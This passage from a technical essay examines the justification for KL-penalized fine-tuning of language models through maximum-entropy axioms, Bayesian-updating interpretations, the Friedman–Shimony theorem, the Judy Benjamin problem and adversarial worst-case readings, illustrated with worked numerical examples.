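*Generalized Maximum Entropy: When and Why you need it* (Ferro, Pos and Somazzi, 2025) defends the wider family for strongly correlated systems, such as some in ecology and economics. A defender of the usual entropy can answer that knowledge of a correlation belongs in the prior or the constraints, where anyone can inspect it. For beliefs, the default seems right to me in cases like the coins, though it is an extra norm that doesn't follow from consistency.

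### Labels, units and ties

Shore and Johnson assume that a system has an unknown true distribution, which their rule is used to estimate, so two ways of reaching the estimate should agree. A policy is not an estimate of a true distribution, so each axiom needs a new justification before it can constrain a policy.

The uniqueness axiom is hard to justify except by convenience. In the three-answer example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, many policies have an expected reward of 1.35. One gives answer C with probability 0.675 and answer A otherwise. A developer who wants only that level of reward could accept any of them. A single target makes training easier to reproduce and evaluate, but any other rule for breaking ties would also provide one.

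The invariance axiom has a stronger case, because engineers ordinarily require that a robot's behaviour not depend on how its actions are encoded. Suppose a delivery robot may travel at any speed from 1 to 2 metres per second, and all speeds earn the same reward. An entropy bonus on speed makes the robot choose uniformly, so it exceeds 1.5 metres per second half the time. If the engineer instead encodes the choice as seconds per metre, from 0.5 to 1, an entropy bonus on that number makes the robot exceed 1.5 metres per second only a third of the time. A KL penalty relative to a fixed reference policy gives the same behaviour under both encodings.

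In 1983, Johnson and Shore added an axiom that reflects the principle of least change. For policies, it means that a reference policy that already meets the requirement should stay as it is.

### Two replies and the rest of the menu

Applied literally to a policy, subset independence means that a requirement on some replies should not change the relative probabilities of the others. If a developer bans answer A, then B and C should keep their reference odds of 3 to 2. A natural extension to rewards is that the relative probability of two replies should depend only on those two replies, whatever else is available. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this condition for human choice in 1959, and it is now called Luce's choice axiom.

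The Gibbs policy satisfies it at a fixed β, because the normalizing sum Z cancels:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π0(y₁)/π0(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Other penalties generally violate it. Consider the counterpart of the α = 2 rule, a penalty of (β/2)(Σ π²/π0 − 1). Provided no probability comes out negative, its optimum is π = π0(1 + (r − r̄)/β), where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward. That average depends on the whole menu. Removing answer A, the worst of the three, has these effects on the odds of C against B:

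| Method | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Squared penalty, β = 1 | 1.18 | 1.78 |
| KL penalty, expected reward of at least 1.35 | 1.81 | 0.67 |

The last row shows that the Gibbs form alone does not guarantee Luce's axiom. Removing A raises the reference policy's average reward to 1.40. If the developer fixes the required reward instead of β, this average already meets the requirement, so the policy returns to the reference odds. Fixing a KL budget has a similar effect, because β then has to change with the menu.

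At a fixed β, Luce's axiom can replace the disputed product assumption, so the derivation needs no assumption about independent systems. The second stage of Shore and Johnson's proof left penalties of the form β Σ π0Φ(π/π0). For any such penalty, the optimal π/π0 is a function h of (r − k)/β, where the constant k makes the probabilities sum to one and so depends on every available reply. Luce's axiom requires the odds between two replies not to depend on k, whatever the menu. This is true only if h is exponential, which again gives the KL divergence.

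Luce's axiom has a clear practical advantage as a requirement on a policy. A language model has far too many possible replies to list, and people usually judge two at a time. Because Z cancels, we can use a comparison of two replies to work out how their odds should change without considering any others. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization relies on this cancellation.

The axiom seems to need exceptions for some sets of options. If a user asks for any restaurant on a list except the cheapest, adding a cheaper one can turn an unacceptable suggestion into a good one. The developer can handle this by letting the reward depend on the prompt, which contains the list. The axiom then applies only to comparisons with the rewards held fixed. Near-copies of a reply are harder to handle because they raise that reply's total share of the probability without adding a real alternative.

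### Unrelated tasks

For system independence, imagine a model that answers two unrelated questions. The reference policy answers them independently, and the total reward is the sum of the two separate rewards. The Gibbs policy also answers them independently, since

π01(y₁)π02(y₂) exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) = π01(y₁) exp(r₁/β) × π02(y₂) exp(r₂/β)

Suppose the reference gets each question right half the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 1. The Gibbs policy gets each question right with probability 0.731, however many unrelated questions the developer includes in the same calculation. Under the squared penalty, the probability for each question is 0.75 with one or two questions, but 0.714 with three. A developer would not want a tax answer to become less accurate because the same calculation included a question about football. This is a good reason to require that adding unrelated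 tasks leave each task's answer probabilities unchanged.

Full independence is a stronger requirement. With two questions, the policy chosen by the squared penalty never gets both wrong. A policy that answers independently with the same 0.75 accuracy gets both wrong 6% of the time, but it also gets both right more often, 56% of the time against 50%. The expected total reward is 1.5 in each case, so an additive reward favors neither policy. The correlation between answers is only a way of behaving and misrepresents nothing, whereas the correlation in the coin example was an unsupported claim about two coins.

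The KL penalty nevertheless charges for it. When the reference answers independently,

KL(π‖π01π02) = KL(π₁‖π01) + KL(π₂‖π02) + I

where π₁ and π₂ are the policy's distributions for each task alone and I is the mutual information, which is zero for independent answers and positive otherwise. The policy pays βI for any coordination and, with additive rewards, gains nothing from it. Caticha's default offers a justification for this charge: the reference was independent, and nobody asked for a change.

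Sometimes a designer does want the change. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a programming problem that has two plausible approaches, only one of which works, and neither the reference nor the reward favours either. Independent attempts choose the same approach half the time, so at least one succeeds in 75% of cases, whereas trying each approach once always succeeds. But if the developer scores the attempts separately and adds the scores, trying each approach once earns no more reward and increases the divergence by log 2, or 0.693 nats.

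The designer can fix this by rewarding the pair as a whole. Suppose β = 1 and a pair earns 2 if it contains at least one success and 0 otherwise. Two different approaches then earn 2, and two identical ones earn 1 on average. The Gibbs policy over pairs picks different approaches with probability 0.731, which raises the success rate to 87%. The rewards are no longer additive, so system independence does not apply and the formula allows coordination. The designer's objection is therefore to adding up the scores, and the axiom does not specify when adding them up is appropriate.

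### Which axioms carry over

Developers have practical reasons, unrelated to truth, to require invariance and the stability of each task's answers. Those who fix β and want to train on comparisons between pairs of replies also have a practical reason to adopt Luce's axiom. They therefore have a reason to use KL(π‖π0) that avoids Uffink's objection. They don't need a counterpart to Caticha and Giffin's evidence from thermodynamics, which has no obvious bearing on how a model should trade reward against change.

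The case for uniqueness and full system independence is much weaker for policies than for estimates of an unknown distribution. The original argument was that a rule should give one best estimate and should not infer connections without evidence. For a policy, uniqueness is only a convenience, and independence is a default that a designer may override whenever coordinated answers are more useful.

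## Fine-tuning read as Bayesian updating

Uniqueness and full independence are easier to justify for beliefs than for policies, so treating the policy as a belief would help a defender of the Gibbs policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) propose this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' theorem multiplies a prior by a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) and rescales the result into a posterior. The Gibbs formula has the same form, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior.

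Korbak and colleagues argue that a policy trained only to maximize expected reward should produce only the highest-scoring text. This would be a failure even if the reward were perfect, they argue, because a language model is supposed to generate a range of text. They conclude that reward maximization is the wrong framework for fine-tuning and that the KL penalty works because it turns the problem into inference.

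But any positive function can replace the likelihood in the formula, and the result will still look like a posterior. The update is Bayesian only if exp(r/β) is the probability of some piece of evidence.

### The optimality event

Korbak and colleagues supply the evidence in an appendix. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for optimality, and define

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

with β = 1. A probability cannot exceed one, so the reward must never be positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all the others achieves this without changing the Gibbs policy. Bayes' theorem then gives π0(y) exp(r(y))/p(O = 1) as the probability of y given O = 1, which is the Gibbs policy. The training objective fits too, since raising the penalized reward brings π closer to π*, as the proof of the optimum showed, and π* is now a posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, a standard way to approximate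 a posterior by optimization. The derivation belongs to a framework called control as inference, which describes an agent, its preferences and its environment in one probability model and finds good behaviour by conditioning on optimality.

For the three-answer example, with the rewards shifted down by 2, the update looks like this:

| Answer | π0 | Shifted reward | Probability of O = 1 | Posterior |
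|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.529 |

Suppose a judge passes each answer with the probability in the fourth column. The reference model's answers pass 38% of the time, and the posterior is the distribution of those that pass. "Optimality" is a misleading name, since A is the worst answer and still counts as optimal 13.5% of the time. Lowering every reward by one more unit would make even C optimal only 37% of the time without changing the posterior, so the reward does not determine which event O is.

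Sometimes O does correspond to something real. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The Gibbs policy at β = 1 is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares the probability that each text is inoffensive, as if two independent readers both had to approve it. Setting β to 5 takes the fifth root, which has no such interpretation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far gives limited guidance on choosing settings like β.

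Rewards learned from comparisons are harder to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap of 2 between C and A means that judges prefer C in 88% of comparisons. But the optimality event requires C to pass 7.4 times as often as A, and the comparisons provide no evidence for that. Judges might find both answers acceptable nearly every time and still prefer C at that rate. Conditioning on acceptability would then leave the reference policy almost unchanged.

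Even with a real judge, the posterior is a belief about an existing answer. It is the right belief for someone who knows that the reference model wrote an answer and that the judge passed it, but who has not seen the answer. Someone who wants to write an answer that passes should write C, which always passes, whereas an answer drawn from the posterior passes only 66% of the time. The example of the bettor with the loaded die showed the same difference between what to believe and what to do.

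Korbak and colleagues also argue from empirical results that reward maximization without a KL term makes models degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes KL divergence from a target distribution but is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalized training. They infer that the success comes from minimizing the divergence, not from maximizing reward. This is good evidence that aiming at a whole distribution helps, but much weaker evidence for the exponential of the reward in particular, because the comparison does not test targets of other shapes.

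### Where the reading is exact

The optimality event becomes unnecessary when the requirement is a pass-or-fail test that must hold with probability one. Let S be the set of outputs that pass, and write π0(·|S) for the reference policy restricted to S and rescaled. Every policy that only gives outputs in S satisfies

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π0(·|S)) − log π0(S)

where π0(S) is the reference's pass rate. The last term is the same for all these policies, so the closest one to the reference is π0(·|S). Minimum relative entropy here is ordinary conditioning, and its result is the filtered model. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse get probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. A developer can sample from this distribution without any training, by discarding each text that fails and generating another.

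This case requires no invented likelihood or temperature, because "the output passes" is an event with a definite probability under the reference. The developer still makes the event true instead of learning that it is true, but a user who sees only outputs that pass the filter should predict them with exactly the reference distribution conditioned on passing.

If passing earns a reward of 1, failing earns 0, and β is finite, the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Starting from a pass rate of one half, this gives 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. The proportions among the passing outputs, and among the failing ones, stay the same. The same update applied to beliefs is Jeffrey's rule, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that makes an event more probable without making it certain. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, note that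 minimum relative entropy generalizes Jeffrey's rule, which generalizes conditioning.

### A posterior without a likelihood

Another option is to drop the event O. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes the optimum as a "Gibbs posterior", a generalized Bayesian update in which exp(r/β) is only a pseudo-likelihood. The exponent r/β need not be the log-probability of any data, so O is unnecessary and rewards can be positive.

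Fan uses this Bayesian reading to connect training methods. Ordinary supervised training on samples from the reference model, with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), has the same target Gibbs policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In Fan's experiments on the Qwen3 models, reward-weighted training performed about as well as standard methods. Fan claims only that the methods share a target, which practical algorithms may not reach.

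Bayesian updating describes fine-tuning accurately, but this reading weakens the case for calling the policy justified. The usual reasons to update by Bayes' theorem require the likelihood to be a probability of evidence, and here it comes from a reward. The remaining benefit is that updating on one reward and then on another gives the same policy as updating on their sum, a property that Wachi and colleagues used for safety training. This is convenient, but it holds at every β, so it cannot show that any particular β is right.

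### Counting batches

The formula can also be connected to conditioning by using many outputs instead of one. This argument grew out of a suggestion Graham Wallis made to Jaynes in 1962. We divide the total probability into N small equal pieces and throw them at random into boxes, one for each outcome. If the resulting distribution violates the constraint, we discard it and start again. As N grows, the distribution that survives most often approaches the MaxEnt distribution. The count is the same as for Jaynes's sequences of throws, but the pieces are portions of probability, so the argument needs no repeated experiment.

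The boxes can also differ in size, so that a piece lands in box y with probability π0(y). The chance of ending up with a distribution p is then

N!/∏(Np(y))! × ∏ π0(y)^(Np(y)) ≈ exp(−N KL(p‖π0))

where the approximation ignores factors that matter less and less to the exponent as N grows. The most frequent survivor is the distribution that satisfies the constraint with the smallest KL divergence from π0.

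If we replace the pieces of probability with actual outputs, we get a theorem called the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we draw batches of N independent outputs from π0 and keep only those whose average reward is c, then as N grows, the distribution of any single output in the kept batches tends to the Gibbs policy with expected reward c. This happens because, by the formula above, nearly all kept batches have frequencies close to the distribution with the smallest divergence. The order of the draws makes no difference, so each position in a batch has those frequencies as its probabilities.

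Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, illustrates the limit with a die that has an average of 5. Exact counts for small batches of fair throws show how quickly the distribution approaches it:

| Face | 2 throws averaging 5 | 10 throws averaging 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
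| 5 | 0.333 | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.461 | 0.478 |

The last column is Jaynes's solution for an average of 5. Ten throws of a fair die average exactly 5 about once in 710 tries.

This gives KL(π‖π0) a meaning that doesn't depend on any axioms. It is the rate at which a batch of reference answers with an unusually high average reward becomes less probable as the batch grows. In the three-answer example, the Gibbs policy with an expected reward of 1.35 has a divergence of 0.323 nats, so the chance that N reference answers average 1.35 or more falls roughly as exp(−0.323N). For a hundred answers, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁴.

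### Why copy a lucky batch?

The developer wants the model to give good answers routinely. It isn't obvious why those answers should resemble the ones the old model would give in a batch that was good by luck, since the developer has not observed such a batch and is not waiting for one.

One defense of the Gibbs policy is that it tends to keep the reference model's good qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as writing grammatically and mostly staying on topic. Batches of the reference model's outputs that score well by chance usually keep these qualities, because losing them would require a second, unrelated coincidence. On this account, the Gibbs policy describes what such high-scoring batches typically look like. The argument is persuasive to the extent that the reference model is good in respects the reward doesn't measure, and it doesn't justify copying the model's faults.

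Bayesian updating and KL-penalized reward maximization can give different policies when reward depends partly on chance outside the policy. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always earns 1, or a gamble that earns 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.6. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and β = 1. Maximizing expected reward minus the KL penalty gives a policy that gambles 40% of the time. Conditioning on optimality gives a 64% probability that the agent gambled, because a winning gamble is so likely to count as optimal. Lucky batches have the same bias, since they contain more winning gambles than the true odds would produce.

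The two calculations agree for a single text reply with a fixed reward, because the environment adds no randomness. They disagree for an agent in an uncertain environment, where 40% is the sensible answer if the goal is expected reward. Variational inference gives 40% only if we hold the gamble's odds fixed. That restriction makes sense because an agent cannot control those odds, but it does not come from Bayes' theorem, which would revise them along with everything else.

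### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

The law of total probability provides a stricter test of whether MaxEnt is Bayesian updating. Under this law, a person's present probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities they might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that MaxEnt can satisfy the law only in a degenerate case.

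Take someone who knows only that a die has six faces and gives each a probability of 1/6. This person is about to learn the expected number of spots and will then adopt the MaxEnt distribution. Each possible expectation corresponds to one value of λ. If F is the person's current distribution over λ, the law of total probability requires

1/6 = ∫ exp(λi)/Z(λ) dF(λ) for i = 1, …, 6

The shortest proof is in an appendix to Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*. Replace the face number i with a continuous variable x and call the right-hand side g(x). Its second derivative is

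g″(x) = ∫ λ² exp(λx)/Z(λ) dF(λ)

which is positive unless F puts all its probability on λ = 0. A function with a positive second derivative curves upward everywhere, so it can take the same value at two points at most. But g has to equal 1/6 at six points. The only way out is λ = 0 with probability one, which means that the person must be sure, before hearing anything, that the expectation will be exactly 3.5. The proof works for any quantity with at least three distinct values.

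A small example shows the conflict. If the person thinks the announced mean is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5, averaging the two MaxEnt distributions gives 0.20 each for one and six, 0.16 each for two and five, and 0.14 each for three and four. The person should already hold these probabilities before the announcement, rather than 1/6 for each face.

Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, explains the problem by considering the middle value. For a three-sided die, MaxEnt gives the middle face a probability of 1/(exp(−λ) + 1 + exp(λ)). This is 1/3 when λ is zero and lower otherwise, so learning the average can lower the probability but never raise it. A Bayesian who knows in advance that the probability can only fall has set it too high.

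Tribus and Motroni soon defended Jaynes in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, arguing that the result demonstrates consistency with Bayes' theorem. They took "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" to mean the same thing. Friedman replied that the first is positive information, which an ignorant person lacks, and that equating the two presupposes MaxEnt. The same difficulty arises if the person learns only that the expectation lies in some interval, because MaxEnt then uses the point of the interval nearest to 3.5.

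The physicist Arthur Hobson accepted the conclusion and called it harmless, since a prediction with probability one may still fail if the data behind it were incomplete. Shimony replied by considering the die's centre of mass. An off-centre weight favours some faces over others, so anyone nearly certain that the long-run average is 3.5 must assign almost no probability to a large range of possible positions for the centre of mass. Someone who claims to know nothing about the die has no basis for doing that.

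### Sequences of throws

In 1985, the philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to turn MaxEnt into a case of conditioning. As Yu explains, nobody can condition on "the expectation is 5" when the only events are sets of die faces. Skyrms enlarged the space to include very long sequences of throws, gave all sequences equal probability, and conditioned on an average of 5. By the Gibbs conditioning principle, the result is the MaxEnt distribution.

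Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that the Friedman–Shimony theorem still applies. If all sequences are equally probable, a long-run average of 3.5 has probability one by the law of large numbers. Skyrms's construction satisfies the theorem in the only possible way, by assigning probability zero to the announcement of any other average.

Yu defends Skyrms by arguing that, in an infinite space, assigning probability one to an average of 3.5 does not logically rule out other averages, so a person who learns that the average is 5 can still condition on it. Yu also argues that every enlarged space implies some distribution over future news. A critic who objects to any such distribution would have to reject every enlarged space, and Bayesian conditioning could then not handle information about expectations. Yu sees no qualitative difference between a distribution that puts all its probability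 on 3.5 and any other.

But Yu describes an alternative that does differ in an important way. Its elements are the possible biases of the die, with a uniform distribution over them. Each face still starts with a probability of 1/6, but the long-run average has a standard deviation of about 0.65 around 3.5, so an average of 4.5 would not be very surprising. Individual throws are also informative. After ten sixes in a row, the probability of another six is 11/16. In Skyrms's space it remains 1/6, so someone using that space could learn from an announcement about the infinite average but never from throwing the die.

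Using biases gives answers that no longer match MaxEnt. For example, van Enk gets a probability of 0.262 for a five, while Jaynes gets 0.240. Seidenfeld therefore seems right that MaxEnt agrees with conditioning only for someone who has effectively ruled out a loaded die.

Skyrms's assumptions are true for fine-tuning. Independent samples from a fixed reference model have no hidden bias to discover, and their long-run average reward is the model's expected reward. Conditioning on a higher average is a valid calculation about those samples, but it isn't learning, because the developer already knows that the reference model will not achieve that average over the long run.

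### Averaging tuned policies

Friedman and Shimony's proof also gives a result about policies, which is derived here from their theorem and which they did not state. Take a mixture of Gibbs policies with the same reference and reward but different values of λ = 1/β. For the mixture to equal π0, we need

∫ exp(λr)/Z(λ) dF(λ) = 1

at every reward level r that the reference can produce. The left side curves upward in r unless λ is always zero, so with three or more reward levels no nontrivial mixture returns the reference.

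When every β is positive, this follows without the theorem, because each policy in the mixture has a higher expected reward than π0. The theorem also covers cases where some policies lower the expected reward. For example, suppose the reward measures formality, with levels 0, 1 and 2 equally common under the reference. Half the users ask for more formal text and get λ = 1, and the other half ask for less formal text and get λ = −1. Across all users, the levels then have probabilities 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378. Average formality is unchanged, but the share of text at level 1 has fallen from a third to about a quarter.

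Posteriors for different possible messages would average back to the prior. Gibbs policies for different required rewards do not, so we cannot treat π0 as the prior for all of them and the required reward as the message. A single Gibbs policy escapes this objection. In the three-answer example, the 38% of reference answers that pass the imaginary judge follow the Gibbs policy, and the 62% that fail have probabilities 0.695, 0.305 and 0. Together they make up π0 exactly. The failing answers do not follow a Gibbs policy for this reward at any β, since they never include C. (A reward with only two levels allows the whole reference to be a mixture of Gibbs policies, or of their limits, because passing and failing are then complementary events.)

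The violation is mostly harmless for a developer, because the current model is not a forecast of its future versions and their average need not equal it. But the theorem undermines the attempt to justify the rule as Bayesian updating on a reward level.

### Judy Benjamin's missing territory

Another challenge to minimum relative entropy has a direct counterpart in fine-tuning. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in 1981 and based it on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in a war game, is lost in an area divided into friendly Blue territory and enemy Red territory. Each territory has a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she considers all four areas equally likely. Her own headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and the radio dies after this message.

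Most people, according to van Fraassen's informal surveys, think that the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5. The message concerns only where she is if she is in Red. Minimum relative entropy raises Blue to 0.533. To see why, let ρ be the new probability of Red. The KL divergence from her old beliefs is

(1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/0.5) + ρ log(ρ/0.5) + ρD

where D = 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 ≈ 0.131 is the cost of changing an even split within Red to 3 to 1. Because D is multiplied by ρ, making Red less probable reduces the total cost. At the minimum, the odds of Red against Blue fall by a factor of exp(−D), or 0.877.

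Grove and Halpern point out that the message makes Blue more probable unless the odds it gives are even. If Judy knew in advance that such a message was coming, she would have reason to raise her probability for Blue before hearing it. This is the same conflict with the law of total probability.

The message is equivalent to a reward constraint. If Red headquarters has a reward of 1, Red second company −3, and both Blue areas 0, then odds of 3 to 1 within Red mean an expected reward of zero. Her original beliefs give −0.5. The solution is the Gibbs distribution with λ = (log 3)/4, about 0.275.

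Now take a model that answers a certain prompt with code half the time and with prose otherwise. A developer wants more of the code to have comments and puts a requirement on the commented share of code replies. The policy closest to the reference also writes less code:

| Commented share before | Required share | Code replies before | Code replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 46.7% |
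| 50% | 100% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |

The first row is the Judy Benjamin problem with different labels. In the last row, the model nearly stops writing code because switching to prose departs much less from the reference than commenting all its code. A filter that discarded uncommented code would have the same effect.

The side effect can also go the other way. At β = 1, a penalty of 1 for uncommented code and a bonus of 1 for commented code both raise the share of code that is commented from 50% to 73%. But the penalty lowers the share of replies that contain code to 41%, while the bonus raises it to 65%. The developer may have thought only about comments, but choosing between a penalty and a bonus also affects how often the model writes code.

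### Repairs and defences

Grove and Halpern get the intuitive answer of 0.5 by ordinary conditioning in a larger space. They treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, not as an order to Judy to change her beliefs. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might assign to the four areas. In this model, the probability headquarters gives Blue is independent of how it divides the remainder within Red. If Judy trusts headquarters, and if it would have sent a message of this form whatever it believed, her probability for Blue stays at 0.5 for any announced odds.

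Van Fraassen objected to leaving Blue at 0.5. If the message had given the headquarters area a probability of 1 given Red, it would apparently have ruled out the Red second company area, and conditioning on that raises Blue to 2/3. Grove and Halpern reply that an announced probability of 1 could mean "within some tiny margin of 1", which describes headquarters' beliefs and does not rule out an area. They list their assumptions and grant that others were possible. They doubt that a generally satisfactory mechanical rule exists, because the right update depends on how the information came about.

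Others defend 0.533. Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, argues that Judy is being charitable to her informant in assuming that the report omits nothing relevant. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that intuition, on closer inspection, supports the MaxEnt answer. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, disputes the charity interpretation and discusses a rival rule from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn, which minimizes KL(π0‖π) instead. That rule keeps Blue at 0.5, and in the tuning example it would keep code at 50%. But it could not enforce the requirements of 100%, because KL(π0‖π) would then be infinite.

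The assumption of charity fits Judy's case poorly, because her radio failed in the middle of the message. It suits a developer better, because the developer writes the requirement and can add whatever is missing. If code should remain half of the replies, the developer can add that as a second constraint. In the first row of the table, this raises the KL divergence only from 0.063 to 0.065 nats. In the last row, it raises the divergence from 0.68 to 2.30 nats, because the model must now write commented code in half of its replies, up from one in two hundred.

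## The worst-case argument for randomizing

If the reward is known and correct, a policy never needs to randomize. Expected reward is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the three-answer example, always answering C gives an expected reward of 2, while the Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives 1.35. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that expected utility is linear in the policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, find it "somewhat unsettling" that penalizing the policy means abandoning an objective that the axioms of utility theory support.

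Uncertainty about the reward does not answer this objection, because averaging over possible rewards only produces another reward function, which also has a deterministic optimum. Suppose a developer thinks C's true reward is 2 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Its expected reward is 1.1, which still beats B's reward of 1, so the model should always answer C. If the probability of 2 falls to 0.6, C's expected reward is 0.8 and the model should always answer B.

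The Bayesian reading does not justify randomizing either. An agent could choose its policy to make the optimality event as probable as possible, but that probability is also linear in the policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, add that this objective is risk-seeking, because its logarithm grows with the variance of the reward as well as with its average. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, with rewards shifted down by 3 and β = 1, the event has probability 0.135 under the safe action and 0.240 under the gamble. The agent would always gamble, although the gamble's expected reward is only 0.6. The usual remedy is to maximize a lower bound on the likelihood, which gives the ordinary penalized objective again. Eysenbach and Levine reply that needing this substitution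 suggests nobody wanted to maximize the likelihood to begin with.

An argument for randomizing requires an objective that is not linear in the policy, such as the worst case over a range of possible rewards.

### Forecasting against the worst case

The argument was first made about forecasts. A forecaster knows only that a die averages 4.5 and must announce a probability for each face. After the throw, the forecaster loses −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability announced for the face that came up. Flemming Topsøe showed in 1979 that announcing the MaxEnt distribution minimizes the worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof and extend the result to other losses.

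The proof uses the earlier result that log p*, for the MaxEnt distribution p*, has the same average under every distribution that satisfies the constraint. Forecasting Jaynes's probabilities therefore gives an expected loss of 1.614 nats whether the die shows only fours and fives, only threes and sixes, or anything else that averages 4.5. By Gibbs' inequality, any other forecast has a higher expected loss when the true distribution is Jaynes's. A uniform forecast always loses 1.792 nats, and a forecast of only fours and fives loses an infinite amount if a six comes up. With a reference distribution π0, the same argument applies to the loss −log(q(x)/π0(x)) and gives minimum relative entropy.

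Log loss suits some forecasting problems. An efficient code uses about −log₂ q(x) bits for outcome x, so the loss measures the length of a message. It also measures how fast a gambler's money grows when the gambler divides it among the outcomes in proportion to q and reinvests the winnings. But the coder and the gambler each use the whole distribution at once. Grünwald and Dawid treat announcing a distribution as a single, non-random act. Someone who announces a probability of 0.347 for a six does not then roll a die to decide what to do, so the theorem gives no reason for a policy to sample its answers.

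A different loss also leads to a different entropy. Squared error, a common way to score forecasts, gives the entropy 1 − Σ pᵢ², whose maximum is the α = 2 rule from Uffink's family. The bettor who wins a dollar for guessing the next face has yet another loss. Always guessing six could win nothing, since the die might show only fours and fives. Guessing three, four, five and six with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 wins at least 25% of the time against every die that averages 4.5. No strategy guarantees more, because no guess wins more than 25% of the time against a die that shows those four faces equally often. The worst case therefore favours randomizing here, but not with Jaynes's probabilities, because guesses drawn from those win only 20% of the time against the die with fours and fives.

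Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should prepare for the worst case. They warn that the approach has its own problems and that MaxEnt still conflicts with Bayesian updating in their more general theory.

### An adversary who changes the rewards

Eysenbach and Levine extended the result to reward. By Gibbs' inequality, the entropy of π is the minimum of E[−log q(y)] over all distributions q, where y is drawn from π. With β = 1, expected reward plus entropy therefore equals the minimum over q of E[r(y) − log q(y)]. The entropy bonus is the expected value of −log q(y) when an imaginary adversary sees the policy and picks q to make that value as small as possible.

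The objective's value is not a lower bound on the reward the policy was trained for, because −log q is never negative and so the adversary only raises rewards. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the best value of the objective is log(e² + e), or 2.31, which is more than either action earns. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) state in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the method is not robust with respect to the training reward.

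Putting the reference policy back into the formula solves this. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that the KL penalty equals the damage done by an adversary who lowers each reward by an amount Δr(y), within a budget:

β KL(π‖π0) = max Σ π(y)Δr(y), subject to Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) ≤ 1

The derivation uses convex duality, which describes a convex function as the upper envelope of its tangents. For the KL penalty this description is

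β KL(π‖π0) = max { Σ π(y)Δr(y) − β log Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β) }

where the maximum is over every function Δr. To check it, recall that the penalized objective for any reward function is at most β log Z. Using Δr as the reward gives

Σ π(y)Δr(y) − β KL(π‖π0) ≤ β log Σ π0(y) exp(Δr(y)/β)

so the expression in braces never exceeds the penalty. The two are equal when π is the Gibbs policy for Δr, which happens when Δr = β log(π/π0). Adding a constant to Δr changes both terms in the braces by the same amount, so we can choose the constant that makes the logarithm zero. That choice turns the second term into the budget. (Spending less than the whole budget never helps the adversary.)

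Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward gives

J(π) = min E[r(y) − Δr(y)]

over all changes within the budget. The objective that developers already maximize is thus a floor on expected reward, and the Gibbs policy has the highest floor. Ortega and Lee had found a version of this in 2014, in which the adversary pays an exponential price instead of keeping to a budget.

The three-answer example at β = 1 shows what the adversary does:

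| Policy | Reward if r is correct | Worst change to the rewards | Reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | None | 0.70 |
| Always C | 2.00 | Lower C by 1.609 | 0.391 |
| Gibbs | 1.35 | Raise A by 1.027, raise B by 0.027, lower C by 0.973 | 1.027 |

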